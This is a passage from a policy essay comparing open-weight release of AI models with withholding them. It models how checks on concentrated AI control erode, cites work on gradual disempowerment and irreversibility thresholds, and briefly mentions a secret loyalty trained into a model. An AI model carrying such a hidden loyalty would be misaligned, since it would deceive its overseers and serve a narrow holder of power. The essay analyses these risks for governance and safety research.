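Society's own defences are the only remedy that doesn't depend on finding the person with the copy. A laboratory that checks DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one whether the customer used Kimi K3, a closed model or a textbook. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) suggests improving the models as well. Under this proposal, the US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards for performance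 and safety. This could give people a safer alternative, but attackers could still choose an older model without the safeguards.

### Whether control locks in the same way

Control can also become entrenched in small steps, but its point of no return probably comes later. Suppose a rival developer, a court, a legislature, the press and a workforce that can strike could each stop a company or government from making its power permanent. If each of the five has an independent 50 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 percent.

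The middle column of the table shows what happens as these checks disappear one by one. In the right-hand column, each loss also lowers the remaining checks' chances by 10 percentage points. This is a crude version of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that losing influence in one part of society makes it harder to keep in others.

| Checks left | Chance of stopping it, if checks are independent | If each loss weakens the rest |
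|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 94% | 87% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but their pattern is almost the opposite of the one for copies. The first few hundred downloads of a model destroy nearly all chance of recalling it, and the next million change little. When independent checks disappear, losing the first causes a drop of 3 percentage points and losing the last causes a drop of 50, so people who judged the danger by the early losses would see little reason to worry.

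If the checks depend on one another, much of the damage happens partway through their loss. When two remain, the chance of stopping the company or government has already fallen to 36 percent, although an observer would still find two working institutions. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome, in which a country still holds elections after they have stopped making much difference.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for this kind of loss. Suppose a tax authority lets AI make its decisions and stops training inspectors. For a few years it could bring back retired staff. Later it would have to rebuild the profession from nothing while a cheaper, faster system was already doing the work, and no finance minister would pay for that. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves and how much an institution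 has delegated. Nobody has measured it, and Kulveit and colleagues list where such tipping points lie among the open research questions.

It is also easy to declare the threshold crossed too soon. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A low level of influence in one year doesn't show that people can't restore it. The same test is useful for a released model. The developer loses control of the copies and any realistic way to recall them almost at once, but society hasn't permanently lost control of the danger if defences can still overtake it.

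The evidence on control so far comes mostly from early steps that people reversed. The US government lifted its order against Anthropic's models after 18 days. Ethiopia became dependent on a Chinese telecommunications supplier and, according to an article in Lawfare, needed years and a rival supplier to regain some of its position. Neither case shows that people could reverse a later step, when there might be no rival left.

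### What remains of the asymmetry

Even if release is gradual, a developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but it can't withdraw the model after publishing it. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is.

But only the developer, or a government that can give it orders, can decide to publish the weights later. If they benefit from entrenched control, they have little reason to publish, and the people harmed by it can't do so themselves. Everyone else can therefore reverse the decision to wait only while they can put pressure on whoever holds the weights.

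Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, shows how much depends on this. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy gets a score:

score = discounted benefits − discounted harms − I

The term I is a one-time penalty for losses that nobody can undo. In the main example, I is 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and zero for controlled access. These values reflect the usual assumption that publishing a model causes permanent losses and restricting it causes none.

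Commey then varied that assumption and twelve others across 2,048 combinations, allowing for permanent losses such as political capture of a closed system. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.8 percent of combinations when its value of I was in the lowest quarter of the range, and in 12.7 percent when I was in the highest quarter. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. But they show that counting entrenched control as a permanent loss can change which policy looks best.

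The model works less well when control becomes permanent late. If defenders get early access, the permanent loss from control grows steadily as the wait lengthens. At Commey's discount rate of 35 percent a year, about 30 percent of that loss has built up after one year and 50 percent after two. If control instead becomes permanent at a threshold, a one-year wait might cause almost none of the loss or nearly all of it, depending on how close the threshold is. A short restriction with a fixed end is therefore safer than an indefinite one, provided that somebody other than the developer can enforce the end date.

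The spread of a model and control over AI are both only partly visible. Publication is easy to see, but distillation and the use of private copies mostly aren't. Government contracts and the ownership of data centres give some public evidence of who controls AI, but a secret loyalty trained into a model leaves none. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. These measures would make slow changes easier to notice, but they wouldn't show where the point of no return is.

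Publishing weights does not always prevent entrenched control either. The Lawfare article compares Chinese open-weight models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that made some countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. The comparison is only partly right, because a country can keep running a downloaded model without the developer's permission. But it may still come to depend on the developer for new versions, particularly if it has built public services around the old ones.

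Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most advanced systems with several stakeholders and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Both measures would preserve some checks on power without making the systems available for public download. They would help much less if all the stakeholders depended on one developer's servers, since that developer could cut them off.

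Withholding the weights and spreading access in these ways seems better than publishing them when defences may not catch up with an ability for many years, as in parts of biology. The case for withholding them is weaker when defenders can catch up in months, because a long restriction then adds little safety and gives whoever holds the weights more time to become hard to challenge.
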